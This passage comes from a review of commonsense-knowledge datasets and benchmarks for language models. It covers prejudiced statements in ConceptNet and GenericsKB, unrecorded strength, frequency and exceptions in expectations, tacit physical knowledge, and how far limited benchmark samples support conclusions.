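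Mehrabi and colleagues also used automatic classifiers to find statements that are positive or negative about a group, such as one linking lawyers with dishonesty. The sentiment classifier rated 4.5% of the ConceptNet statements and 36.5% of the GenericsKB ones as positive or negative. The true figure for ConceptNet is probably higher, because the classifier detected only 26% of the statements that human workers had labelled as prejudiced. GenericsKB's full sentences from websites also contain more emotional words for a classifier to detect than ConceptNet's short phrases do.

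Deleting such statements can make a model's output less valid. When Mehrabi and colleagues retrained a model on the neutral part of ConceptNet, the share of its output that people judged neutral rose from 55.8% to 60.5%, but the share they judged valid fell from 55.8% to 49.9%. Some of the deleted statements were presumably true and useful. Some prejudices are also expectations that many people hold. A dataset meant to describe what people expect would have to record how common these prejudices are and who holds them, while a dataset for training a chatbot might leave them out.

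### Strength, exceptions and what people can't put into words

Most of these datasets do not record how strong an expectation is. Someone may be certain that a dropped glass will fall and only fairly confident that it will break, but ATOMIC doesn't record either degree of confidence. The number of workers who gave an answer is a poor substitute. If 30% of the population would list something, then in a sample of three workers, none will mention it 34% of the time, one will 44% of the time, two will 19% of the time, and all three will 3% of the time. A researcher who sees one mention can't tell whether 10% or 50% of the population would have listed it.

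The frequency of events is missing too. Gordon and Schubert argue that commonsense reasoning requires knowing how often people do ordinary things, such as eat a sandwich, go to sleep or get married. They used simple text patterns to sort everyday events into frequency categories. For instance, "I hadn't slept in days" suggests that people normally sleep at least once a day. The method makes good use of what people take for granted, but it works only for events whose absence somebody finds worth mentioning.

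Exceptions to an expectation are hard to store because there are so many. Coffee keeps people awake unless it is decaffeinated, they drink it every night or they are exhausted. An ATOMIC worker sees the event without these details and writes "alert". The form has no field for exceptions, so the answer looks the same whether the worker thought of three or none. Researchers could collect some exceptions by asking a second group when the answer would be wrong. This would also show which expectations people hold firmly, since those should produce fewer or stranger exceptions.

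People may be unable to put some expectations into words. Gordon and Van Durme suggest that people are born with some basic knowledge or learn it by handling things before they can talk. Their examples include that solid objects keep their shape and that one object can't be in two places at once. Adults can state these facts if asked, but they would find it much harder to say how far a full cup can tilt before it spills, although anyone who carries coffee across a room acts on an expectation about it.

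A written form will never capture that kind of knowledge well, however many people fill it in. Researchers could instead show people short videos, stop each one at a random moment, and ask viewers to point to where the coffee will be a second later. They could also measure how quickly people notice an impossible event. The results would be positions and reaction times, which are harder to turn into a test for a language model but closer to the expectation itself.

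### When a sample is enough

A benchmark can be an excellent test even if it covers only a tiny fraction of human expectations. An opinion poll of 1,000 randomly chosen people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, whether the country has five million inhabitants or 300 million. In the same way, 1,000 randomly chosen expectations would be enough to estimate how well a model does on all of them.

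The reply is right about size, but it depends on random selection. A simple formula shows how much this matters:

A = c · a + (1 − c) · b

Here *c* is the share of expectations that belong to the kinds a test samples, *a* is the model's accuracy on those kinds, *b* is its accuracy on the rest, and *A* is its overall accuracy. Suppose *c* is 70% and the model scores 95% on the test. If it does equally well on the other kinds, its overall accuracy is also 95%, so the test score is accurate despite the gaps. If it gets only 60% of the other kinds right, its overall accuracy is 84.5%. If *b* is unknown, *A* could be anywhere from 66.5% to 96.5%.

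There are good reasons to think that *a* and *b* can differ. In *Global PIQA*, the best openly available model scored 88.1% on the translated questions in European languages and 60.5% in those of sub-Saharan Africa. The questions were the same, so the gap mainly reflects how well the model handles each language, but somebody who tested it only in European languages would have badly overestimated it. With unstated expectations, reporting bias can affect both the training text and the test. An obvious fact may rarely appear in the training text for the same reason that no worker thought of testing it. The work on colours suggests that large models overcome some of this bias, but researchers can find out where they don't only by deliberately testing obvious facts.

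A limited sample is enough if researchers draw only the conclusions it supports. SWAG can show whether one model is better than another at continuing video captions, as long as its cues don't help one model more than the other. The Story Cloze Test can show that a model fails on endings that every rater agreed on, which is informative no matter how many other endings are missing. Neither score measures what share of human common sense a model has.

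Gaps do more harm when researchers treat a missing answer as a wrong one. Shen and colleagues' model had a precision of 68% against their own annotations, but 80% when people judged its links directly. In one case, the annotations listed generosity as a character trait of someone who accepts an apology, while the model could give it as the person's motive, which is also reasonable. A multiple-choice test mostly avoids this problem because the model must choose from a list. The problem remains when a test compares free answers with three workers' responses. A model could lose points for answering that PersonX needs water to make coffee, because all three workers thought it too obvious to mention.
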